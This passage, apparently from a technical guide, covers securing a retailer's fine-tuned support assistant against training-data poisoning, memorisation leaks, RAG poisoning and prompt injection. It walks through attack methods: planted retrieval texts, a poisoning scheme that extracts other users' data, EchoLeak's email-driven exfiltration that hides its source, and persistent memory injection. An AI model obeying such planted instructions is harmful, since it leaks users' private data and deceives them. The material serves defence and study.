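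To guarantee an answer against 100 poisoned conversations, the retailer would need a lead of 201 votes, which would require at least 201 models even if they all agreed. Each model would learn from about 100 conversations, and *Deep Partition Aggregation* found that using many very small subsets reduces accuracy. The retailer could get more protection from fewer models by putting all of a customer's conversations in the same subset. The k in the formula would then count customers instead of conversations, so 50 false conversations from one account could change only one vote.

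Voting can also help when the guarantee doesn't cover the whole attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of a preference dataset and compared one model trained on all of it with 20 models trained on separate subsets. The attack success rate reached 48.9 per cent for the single model, depending on the model and the target, but stayed below 6 per cent for the 20 models voting together. Each subset would still have been about 10 per cent poisoned, so a smaller share of poisoned data can't explain the improvement.

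If the retailer split its data into 20 subsets, each would contain about five poisoned conversations, far fewer than most of the earlier backdoors needed. Because the models vote on real questions, the retailer doesn't have to guess the trigger, although Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The retailer could reserve voting for answers that promise money, or use it only for screening. To screen the data, it would train 20 trial adapters, ask each the same questions, and inspect the subset behind any adapter that gave an odd answer. Screening takes much less computing than voting on every answer, but it can miss a backdoor if none of the questions contains the trigger.

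### Reading a sample by hand

People can notice things that no one thought to put in a filter's instructions, but they can read only a small part of the data. If 100 of 20,000 conversations are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is about

(1 − 100/20,000)³⁰⁰ = 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

A sample of about 590 conversations reduces the chance of missing every poisoned one to 5 per cent and takes about ten hours to read at a minute per conversation. If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned conversations they see, they need to read about 1,160 to have the same chance of noticing at least one.

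The sample of 590 conversations would contain only about three of the 100 poisoned ones, so it serves mainly as a warning, and the retailer would still have to find the rest. Reviewers can start with what the three have in common, such as a brand, a delivery address or the time of day.

Sampling by topic is much more efficient when the retailer knows what an attacker would want. Suppose 2,000 of the conversations are about refunds and include all the poisoned ones. A random sample of 300 from that topic would contain about 15 poisoned conversations, and the chance of finding none would be negligible. The retailer should therefore spend most of its reading time on refunds, discounts and account changes, but also read a smaller random sample of everything else to look for attacks it hasn't predicted.

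### The order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they reduce the work for the expensive ones. The costs below are for one monthly run.

| Check | Main cost | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare counts by account, topic and rare word with an earlier month | Very little computing | Read the conversations behind any sudden rise |
| Moderation and embedding filters | One pass with small models | Set flagged records aside and read a sample of them |
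| Language model judge | 20,000 requests to a larger model | Have staff confirm flags that concern money or policy |
| Reading by people | About ten hours for 590 conversations | Search for others like any poisoned record they find |
| Trial adapters trained with and without each source | One extra training run per source | Investigate any source that changes the answers |
| Influence ranking | A trained model and a gradient for every record | Use it to trace a fault that a trial has revealed |
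| Voting on live answers | Running many models for every answer | Reserve it for high-risk answers |

The retailer can measure its own filters by adding harmless poisoned records to a copy of the data and counting how many each filter catches. An attacker's records may be harder to catch, so this test probably overestimates how well the filters work. The model still needs testing later, even if the data passes every check. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

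### When to reject a whole source

Removing single records is reasonable when the filter catches most of the poison and the retailer can explain how it got in. If staff confirm c poisoned records among those flagged, and the filter catches a share r of all poison, the estimated number it missed is

m = c(1 − r)/r.

If 20 poisoned records are confirmed and the filter catches 80 per cent, about 5 remain. If it catches only 7 per cent, about 266 remain, and removing the 20 would achieve little. The retailer should reject the source if m is anywhere near the number of records that changed the model in its own trial with a harmless backdoor. It should be stricter with a source that it repeats during training, such as the staff-written examples, because each record has several times the usual influence.

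The source should be defined as narrowly as the evidence allows. For customer conversations, it might be a group of accounts that share a payment card. For purchased data, it might be one supplier's entire delivery, because someone who could plant 20 records in it could probably have altered any of the others. If an insider changed the assistant's standing instructions, every reply written under them is suspect, even if each looks harmless.

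The retailer should also reject a source if a trial adapter behaves badly when trained with it and normally when trained without it, and nobody can find the records responsible. Filters that missed the poison once are unlikely to make the source safe. If rejecting the source leaves too little data for the monthly run, the retailer can keep using last month's adapter while it investigates, because the help articles still supply current prices and policies.

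## Keeping training records from leaking out of the model

An unpoisoned training set still contains what customers wrote. Even if redaction finds 99 per cent of identifiers, about 600 remain in the retailer's 20,000 conversations. The risk of a stranger extracting one from the assistant depends on memorisation, which happens when a model retains training text closely enough to reproduce it.

### How to measure memorisation

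Extraction tests check whether a model will reproduce a record. In the definition that *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses, the end of a record is k-extractable if the model writes it exactly after reading the k tokens before it, always choosing the most probable next token. The memorised percentage is then

Mem = 100 × (number of records with an extractable ending) / (number of records in the set).

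An engineer can compute this measure after each pass through the training data and stop training when it starts to climb. A test should also repeat each prompt several times with random sampling switched on, because a model that always chooses the most probable token gives only one answer per prompt. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that random sampling consistently reveals more memorised text.

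Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. It can do harm even if the model never repeats the record. For example, if everyone in the set had complained about the same medical product, knowing that someone's record was in it reveals that they complained. The attacker gives each candidate record a score, such as how much more probability the fine-tuned model assigns to it than a similar model that wasn't trained on it. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

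A third method plants invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data, so that the tester knows exactly what to look for. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, score each canary z by its exposure,

exposure(z) = log₂ |U| − log₂ rank(z),

where U is a set of possible secrets of the same form and the rank is z's place when the attacker sorts them from most to least likely. With 1,024 possible order codes, a planted code that comes first has an exposure of 10, and one that comes 512th has an exposure of 1.

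Membership scores are a poor guide to which training records a model will reproduce. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used an attack that identified training records with an AUC above 0.96 on several unprotected models. In the study's main runs, the same score predicted which records a model would reproduce with an AUC of only 0.54. The retailer should therefore test extraction directly, by planting invented addresses in a trial copy of its data and trying to extract them from a model fine-tuned on that copy. If it plants 300 and recovers none, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

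### Repeated records, several passes and small sets

The November study by Noor and colleagues shows how strongly repetition affects leakage. They trained adapters for four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times, and training made three passes through the data. The attacker knew the text just before each secret and asked the model to continue it.

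The models almost never reproduced secrets that appeared only once in the training data. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16 per cent of secrets that appeared five times and 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times, while Gemma-2-2B reproduced 47 and 88 per cent. Two other models needed more repetition. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at up to ten appearances but 62 per cent at fifty, and VaultGemma-1B, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy, reproduced 46 per cent at fifty. Because each repetition level used different secrets, the team also tested the same 50 secrets at every level in Gemma-2-2B. Extraction rose from 0 per cent at one appearance to 36 per cent at five and 90 per cent at ten.

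Each pass over the training data repeats every secret in it, so a secret that appeared ten times in this study's data went through training 30 times over three passes. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that beyond a certain number of repetitions, models tend to memorise the data and perform worse on new data, so extra passes can harm both privacy and quality.

The retailer's November run draws each conversation about once, which lowers the risk. Its regular customers are more exposed. If redaction misses the same lower-case email address in ten of a customer's conversations, the model trains on it ten times, which is between the study's two-appearance and five-appearance levels. Removing duplicates won't help, because the conversations differ. Staff-written examples appear five times each on average, so they should never contain a real customer's details.

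A small training set raises the risk mainly because the model tends to see each example more often. If the retailer made 25,000 draws from the 1,000 staff-written examples alone, the model would see each one 25 times. There is weaker evidence that size matters when the number of passes stays the same. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, trained models for three passes on clean sets of different sizes and then tried to recover the questions in them. From Llama-3.1-8B they recovered 1.80 per cent of 2,500 examples, 1.90 per cent of 5,000 and 0.56 per cent of 10,000. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar drop at 10,000, but they recovered about 90 questions from each of its two larger sets, so the lower percentage may only reflect the fixed number of attempts.

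Memorisation also varies with the overlap between passages and the size of the model. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that memorised passages share far more runs of eight tokens with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other passages do. In a support log, much of this shared text is harmless, such as a standard apology, but a standard sentence also makes it easier to prompt the model for an address that follows it. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), earlier research consistently shows that larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions to do so. If the retailer uses a model with 8 billion weights, it should treat the figures from Noor and colleagues as a low estimate.

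### Poisoned examples that expose other people's records

In their main experiment, published in September, Furukawa and Oprea tested whether one contributor to a training set could make a model reveal what other contributors wrote. The attacker submits ordinary questions with answers, and for each one adds a second exchange in which someone requests a question on that topic and the reply is the same question. Training on these pairs teaches the model to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data, including other people's. After the model is released, the attacker requests questions on hundreds of topics and collects the replies. The attacker sees only the released model's text output and doesn't need to know which model the company started from.

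The team added 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones from two public datasets, one of mathematics and one of mathematics and coding. They counted a question as extracted nearly verbatim if only minor wording had changed. The table gives the percentage of other people's questions that were extracted, for four of the eight combinations of model and data.

| Model and data | No poison | 50 poisoned | 100 poisoned | 200 poisoned |
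|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 2.38 | 8.84 | 8.44 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and coding | 1.90 | 5.85 | 6.07 | 6.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.84 | 4.55 | 6.48 | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and coding | 1.19 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.47 |

In the first row, 50 poisoned examples raised extraction to 3.71 times the rate without poison, and in the second to 3.08 times. The attack doesn't always work. In the last row, 50 examples lowered the rate. On a set of short financial instructions, the attack also lowered extraction from both Qwen models, but raised it for Llama and another model. Chance can't explain the large increases, because before fine-tuning the model in the first row produced only 0.04 per cent of the questions and the model in the second produced none.

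As with many backdoors, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the extraction rate from Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 6.5 and 7.5 per cent as the clean data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

Filtering did little to stop the attack. The researchers judged the filters by F1, which combines precision P and recall R, here for finding poisoned examples instead of identifiers:

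F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that catches nothing, and it is high only when precision and recall are both high. The best filter, a detector of unusual text that looked only at the replies, had a precision of 0.369, a recall of 0.388 and an F1 of 0.378. Five of the ten set-ups caught nothing, and a language model judge caught 4 per cent of the poisoned examples. Even the best filter would leave about 61 of 100 poisoned examples, more than the 50 that were enough in the first two rows.

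This attack combines two problems that the retailer might otherwise give to different teams: tampering with the training data, usually to change the model's behaviour, and questioning the model to extract what it learned. The same customer does both, and each makes the other more effective. Limiting how many conversations one account can add to a training run therefore protects other customers' privacy as well as the accuracy of the answers. A test on clean data may underestimate leakage, so the trial data should include some exchanges of this kind.

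A customer of the retailer would be in a weaker position than the attacker in the table, because the assistant writes the replies. The researchers also tested this weaker attack, using a hosted chatbot to generate both the questions and the replies. With 100 poisoned examples, extraction rose in all eight combinations of model and data, but only to between 1.08 and 1.61 times the rate without poison. An annotation firm or a data supplier could write both the questions and the replies and get the stronger effect.

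The retailer also benefits from training only on replies. The main experiments trained the models to produce the questions as well. When the team trained on replies alone, extraction from the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics fell from 6.48 to 1.70 per cent, compared with 1.19 per cent without poison. Poisoning still increased the number of questions extracted in reworded form in all four combinations tested, because the second exchange puts a question in the reply. A support assistant has almost no reason to write a customer's question for them, so the retailer can reject any conversation in which it does. The retailer should measure how well that rule works, since the judge in the study missed nearly all of the poison despite instructions to remove examples that didn't fit the task.

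### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training, whoever wrote the record and however the attacker questions the model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, M a training procedure that includes random noise, and S any set of possible results, such as all the adapters that would reveal a certain address. The guarantee is

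Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The failure term δ is a small probability by which the result may exceed the limit set by ε. Noor and colleagues used a δ of 0.00001 in their experiments.

Suppose that without a customer's conversation, the chance of training an adapter that reveals their address is one in a million. Ignoring δ, including the conversation can raise it to at most these levels:

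| Budget | Conversations from this customer | Largest factor | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | e¹ ≈ 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 8 | 1 | e⁸ ≈ 2,981 | 0.3 per cent |
| 1 | 5 | e⁵ ≈ 148 | 148 in a million |

The last row follows because each of the five conversations can multiply the chance by 2.7, so a budget of 1 per conversation is a budget of 5 for this customer. The retailer can make the guarantee apply to each customer by training on only one conversation per customer or by having the software treat everything a customer wrote as a single record.

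The standard training algorithm, DP-SGD, changes how the software updates the weights after each batch:

1. Compute a separate gradient g for every example, which describes the adjustment that the example calls for.
2. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length and C a fixed limit. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays the same.
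3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise from a bell curve, with a spread proportional to C, to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.

Clipping ensures that no single conversation can move the weights by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. The software tracks how much of the privacy budget has been used, and each extra pass over the data either uses more of it or requires more noise.

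Clipping alone isn't enough to prevent extraction. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, it cut the extraction rate for Gemma-2-2B from 88 to 41 per cent when secrets appeared ten times, but raised the rate for Gemma-3-1B from 62 to 83 per cent when they appeared fifty times. With noise added for a privacy budget of 5, the team extracted no secrets from any of the four models in 9,600 attempts, or when they sampled ten answers per secret. Budgets of 3 and 8 also gave no extractions at the levels tested. The formal guarantee can't fully explain these results, because fifty copies at a budget of 5 have a combined budget of 250, which permits practically anything. The results are therefore evidence only about these particular attacks on small models.

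Marek and colleagues show that a stronger attacker might still identify training records at a budget of 8. They trained adapters for a model with 1 billion weights on SAMSum, a set of chat messages with summaries. An attacker who could train a similar adapter on other messages from the same set identified training records with an AUC of 0.86 without privacy protection, 0.69 at a budget of 8 and 0.50 at 0.1. For the retailer, that attacker would be an insider. An attacker who could only compare the adapter with the original public model scored 0.51 in all three cases. They also found that, at the same budget, data resembling a model's original training text leaks more than unfamiliar data.

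### The cost in accuracy

The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. Noor and colleagues measured accuracy on two ordinary tasks, sorting news stories into four topics and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The figures are percentages, and the private runs used a budget of 5.

| Model | News topics, no protection | News topics, private | Sentence pairs, no protection | Sentence pairs, private |
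|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 58.0 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7 | 47.8 | 54.1 | 32.4 |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four, lost the least.

These losses may be larger than necessary, because the team kept the comparison fair by using the same learning rate and batches of 64 examples with and without noise. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) explains that private training depends on very large batches, because the software adds the noise once per batch and a larger batch spreads it over more examples. In that study, each private model took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A company with millions of records can easily use such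 batches, but for the retailer, a batch of 4,000 would be a fifth of its conversations, leaving five updates per pass through the data.

The retailer had planned to train on real conversations only if they clearly beat staff-written examples. It should run that comparison with privacy protection on, because that is the version it would release. If the adapter trained on real conversations with this protection does no better than the one trained on staff-written examples, the retailer can leave customers' conversations out and avoid the risk of leaking them. If it does better, a privacy budget of 8 for each customer is a reasonable start, as long as nobody describes it as a strong guarantee.

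### Duplicates, tenants, filters and rate limits

Cheaper controls each block one route and leave others open.

| Control | What it reduces | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Repetition of the same text | A detail that recurs in different conversations |
| Separate adapters per tenant | Leakage from one tenant to another | Leakage between people within a tenant |
| Output filters | Recognisable identifiers in answers | Reworded or disguised information |
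| Rate limits | The number of attempts | Many accounts, or a patient attacker |
| Short retention | Stored copies that someone could steal, sell or misuse | Anything the weights have already learned |

Removing duplicates has the best evidence relative to the effort it takes. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites a 2022 experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on data with duplicates and near-duplicates removed. Removing duplicates would also have prevented most of the extraction in the repetition study, where the repeated secrets were exact copies. The retailer can go further by searching the finished training set for any email address, phone number or rare name that appears more than once, and deleting every occurrence.

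A tenant is one customer or group whose data must be kept apart from others' on a shared system. Suppose the retailer's software company ran assistants for 20 shops. One adapter trained on all their conversations could reveal information about one shop's customers to another's. If each shop has its own adapter, the server loads the one for the shop where the customer is logged in. These adapters are small and take little storage, but keeping the data separate requires three precautions. The login system must choose the adapter, because a customer might talk the model into switching. The server must also store each shop's answers separately. Finally, every adapter must start from the original model, because starting from a shared adapter trained on all the shops would carry their data into each of the 20.

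If the company trains on each shop's 1,000 conversations separately instead of on a pool of 20,000, it may make more passes over the data to get the same quality, and more passes increase memorisation. Separate training also doesn't solve the retailer's problem, because all its customers use one assistant and it can't train an adapter for each of them.

An output filter checks each answer before the customer sees it. If the filter blocked only identifiers from the training set, an attacker could try several addresses and learn which one was in the set by seeing which was blocked. It is safer to block every email address, phone number and street address except those in the logged-in customer's account, the current conversation or a public help article. This catches a memorised address even if the redaction software missed it, but it can't catch an account of someone's illness or a phone number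 written out in words. Comparing answers with the training text would also miss some leaks, because in the first row of the poisoning table extraction by meaning was higher than near-verbatim extraction, at 9.68 against 8.84 per cent.

Rate limits slow extraction. In their standard test, Furukawa and Oprea sampled 100 replies per topic from a list of about 400 topics, or up to 40,000. With ten times as many replies, extraction from the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.48 to 19.31 per cent. If the retailer allowed 50 messages a day per account, 80 fake accounts could still send 40,000 in ten days. But if each message were a separate conversation, they would add a fifth to the retailer's monthly traffic, so an alarm on total volume could reveal an attack that the per-account limit missed.

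### Stored conversations and the Character.AI sale

Conversations can also leak from storage without anyone querying the model, as they did in the Fireworks breach. Deleting conversations sooner limits how many a breach can expose. At 200,000 conversations a month, the retailer would hold 400,000 if it deleted each one after two months and 12 million if it kept them for five years.

Besides a breach, a change of ownership can put data at risk. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that the company had stored every exchange on its servers. The company planned to auction its platform along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million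 of them registered to minors.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected in court to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors, and the company's records linked each chat to a profile, an IP address and sometimes a risk score. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," but under the proposed terms the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and to require any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

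Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will run the service and users will keep their accounts and chat histories. The accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer. A court hearing on the sale is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

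Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale meets one of the objections, but adults still depend on the buyer's stated commitment to privacy. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported in November that promises on users' privacy would end when the sale closed. The sale also includes Character.ai's models. If any of them were trained on minors' chats, excluding those accounts would not remove what the models retain from them.

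For the retailer, a promise in a privacy policy is weaker protection than deletion, because a future owner, a creditor or a court may see the matter differently. It could set limits such as these:

| Stored copy | Suggested limit | Reason to keep it that long |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted conversations | 60 days | Staff need them for the monthly run and to check redaction |
| Error reports and debugging logs | 14 days | Engineers need time to fix faults |
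| Redacted training set | Two months after withdrawing its adapter | Investigators may need to trace a false answer to its source |
| Manifests and hashes | Several years | They show what went into each run without containing readable text |

Keeping data for a shorter time makes poisoning harder to investigate. Keeping the redacted set longer than the originals is a compromise, since most evidence of poisoning survives redaction. Retention limits must also cover backups and suppliers' copies. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend securely erasing a drive before reusing or discarding it, for example by overwriting the data or destroying the encryption key.

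### Legal duties on reuse and deletion

Data protection law often restricts the reuse of conversations, even when the company collected them lawfully. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. It may generally reuse the data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or a specific law allows it. A customer who asks about a parcel may not expect the message to train a model, so the retailer should assess whether the law allows this use and inform customers before the first training run. Regulators elsewhere also enforce limits on reuse, as South Korea's did when it fined Scatter Lab.

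The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data in identifiable form no longer than its purpose requires, and to erase it on valid request. Redacted conversations may still count as personal data if a reader could work out who wrote them. If the law also covers the model, the retailer may have to retrain it, so it must be able to find every conversation from a given customer in its training sets. It can do this with the manifests and intake log, as long as a separate, protected table links customers to record numbers.

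In the United States, the rules depend more on the state, the kind of data and what the company promised. The Illinois Attorney General cites a federal rule that requires a company to get a parent's verified consent before it passes on the personal details of a child under 13. The 42 attorneys general argue that bankruptcy does not release a company from such laws. The retailer should apply its deletion dates to everyone and write them into its contracts, including any contract for the sale of the business.

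## Connecting live documents and databases

The retailer's assistant reads help articles and order records while it answers. A false article can therefore mislead customers immediately, and a missing permission check can show one customer another customer's order.

### One question from search to answer

Suppose a logged-in customer asks on 20 November, "Can I still return the coat I bought on 2 November?" The assistant needs the returns policy, which allows 30 days, and the customer's order record. The software prepared the policy articles for search in advance, and it retrieves the relevant policy and the order record when the customer asks.

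| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The returns article becomes several passages | A cut separates "30 days" from the exception for sale items | Answers give the rule without its exceptions |
| Embedding | One model embeds both the passages and the question | After an upgrade, a new model embeds questions but the passages keep their old embeddings | Ordinary questions bring up unrelated articles |
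| Search | The five closest passages include the current policy | An outdated or planted passage takes its place | A new article suddenly lies behind many answers |
| Permission check | The customer gets public articles and their own order | The software skips the check or uses an old list of permissions | The log shows a record that belongs to someone else |
| Assembly | The software joins its standing instructions, the passages, the order and the question | A passage loses the label that shows its source | The saved input contains text of unknown origin |
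| Answer | The model replies that 12 days remain | The model invents a deadline or follows an instruction in a passage | The answer has a figure that no passage contains, or a link to an outside site |

The customer may get a fluent answer even when a step fails, so the retailer should log which passages and records were used for each answer and which version of each article. If an answer includes a promise of 90 days, an engineer can then check whether that figure was in a passage or the model made it up. Logging only identifiers is enough for this and avoids creating another copy of customers' details.

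### How a planted document changes an answer

A planted text has to meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues set out in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Search must rank it among the few passages closest to the question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would rank highly but contain no false answer. The team therefore built each text P from two parts,

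P = S ⊕ I,

where S makes the text resemble the question, I supports the false answer, and ⊕ means joining them.

The model gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the chosen questions after the attacker planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 others. The attacker couldn't read the database, query the model or inspect the search software. Rewording and a check for unnaturally unpredictable text did not stop the attack. The database's size offers little protection because a planted text competes only with passages on the same subject, and the retailer may have just three or four passages about return deadlines.

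Later attacks need fewer poisoned texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods. Defences have also improved, but none is complete. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences, in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk. *ShieldRAG* (November 2026) presents a defence that is competitive with others against both single and combined attacks.

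Dahal and Xiong (2026) show in *Prevented is Not Protected* how much the choice of defence matters. They put 100 questions from each of two public datasets to Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, with five retrieved passages per question. They compared its answers with and without poisoned passages, and with and without each defence. Another model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's false claim. The table gives the percentage of answers that did when the attacker had added one passage.

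| Defence | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42 |
| A warning in the instructions about unreliable evidence | 61 | 55 |
| TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts | 11 | 7 |

The warning made things worse, but TrustRAG helped. Searching the HotpotQA answers for the false claim didn't show this improvement, because the researchers found the claim in 60 of 100 answers with or without TrustRAG. Many of the answers produced with TrustRAG mentioned the claim to question or reject it.

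They also tested detectors that make the assistant decline to answer if the retrieved passages look suspicious. One detector stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one poisoned passage but none when there were five, probably because five planted passages can fill the whole input and leave no genuine passages for comparison. A newer model might detect contradictions between passages more often than Llama 3 does. But it can't determine from its training whether this retailer allows 30 days or 90, so a consistent set of false passages could still cause a wrong answer.

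### Instructions in documents and tool results

Planted text can contain instructions instead of a false fact. If the assistant follows them, the attacker can affect more than the answer to one question, because the assistant may be able to search private records or send messages. The text can arrive in a document or in a tool result, which is whatever a database query, web search or other program returns to the model. At the retailer, a courier's note in an order record would reach the model as a tool result.

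EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case. Copilot is an assistant for office work that searches an employee's emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal information from it by sending one email, without the employee clicking on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack had five stages:

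1. The outsider sent an email with instructions that appeared to address the employee and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through.
2. The email was long and covered many office subjects, so that Copilot's search would retrieve part of it for many different questions.
3. When the employee asked about one of those subjects, Copilot read the email alongside private material. It followed the instructions and put the most sensitive details into the web address of an image.
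4. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise the format of this one.
5. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. It would have refused to contact an unknown site, but the request went through an approved Microsoft service, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

The email also asked its reader not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite the source of the trouble.

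Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft had begun to fix the problem by April, completed the fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim made its research public. Customers didn't have to do anything to get the fix, and Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft said that the attack had affected no customers.

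Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the official ratings support its account. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes that score to Microsoft and reports a score of 7.5 in the US vulnerability database.

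Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and links of this format from outside content, and that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages from Copilot in some contexts. These changes blocked one way to steal data, but researchers have found others. In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a chain of flaws that could let an attacker steal emails and login codes from Copilot after one click. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together named ReLeak, that needed no click.

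*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool collect private details from a Gmail inbox and send them to the attacker. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have found no trace of the attack in its own logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

Willison (2025) points out that such attacks combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and the ability to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The retailer's assistant needs access to private data to answer questions about orders, and exposure to an attacker's text is hard to rule out, so the best one to remove is the ability to send data out.

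### Agent memory

Some assistants save notes from one conversation to use in later ones, so an injected instruction can keep working for months. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes the attack in two phases. First, a user asks a harmless question about an outside text, image or PDF, and the assistant stores a rule hidden in that material as if it were the user's preference. Later, when the user requests a different task, the assistant retrieves the rule and applies it.

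*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this in November on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with five open-source memory systems. The model worked through series of tasks such as banking and travel planning, and the researchers added an attacker's text to a single tool result. In the task where the model read the text, it carried out the attacker's aim 21 to 25 per cent of the time. The table shows what happened in the later tasks, in per cent. For the last column, another model had repeatedly revised the text to work better with each memory system.

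| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs with at least one later task affected | The same, with the revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 46 | 71 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 39 | 67 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 25 | 30 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 17 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 15 | 40 |

The differences come partly from what each system keeps. Mem0 may drop the instruction when it extracts facts from a conversation. Graphiti keeps the full text but retrieves short statements about how things are related, which often leave the instruction out. The revised texts also worked on three other models.

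The attack was weaker in a separate test where memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations when the attack text arrived. The text then affected at most 5 per cent of later tasks, and none with Letta, but it still affected at least one later task in 45 per cent of runs with Memora. An assistant that has just started to keep notes on a customer may therefore be at more risk than one with a long record.

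Companies already use this technique for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites hide instructions in their "Summarize with AI" buttons telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The United Nations University describes a flaw called CoSnitch, in which a web page could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary. The instructions remained even after the user changed passwords or devices. The security company Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026.

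A filter that looks for commands would miss some attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a network manual that describes entering a password on an outside site as standard procedure. The text contains no command, but the agent stores it as company policy. *MemLineage* (2026) describes MINJA, an attack that plants memories using only ordinary queries, without a document.

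The retailer's assistant doesn't need free-form memory. If managers want it to remember a customer's shoe size or preferred delivery day, the software can store those in fixed fields that only that customer can change. These fields have no room for an instruction, and they can affect only that customer's conversations.

### Leaks between tenants and lost permissions

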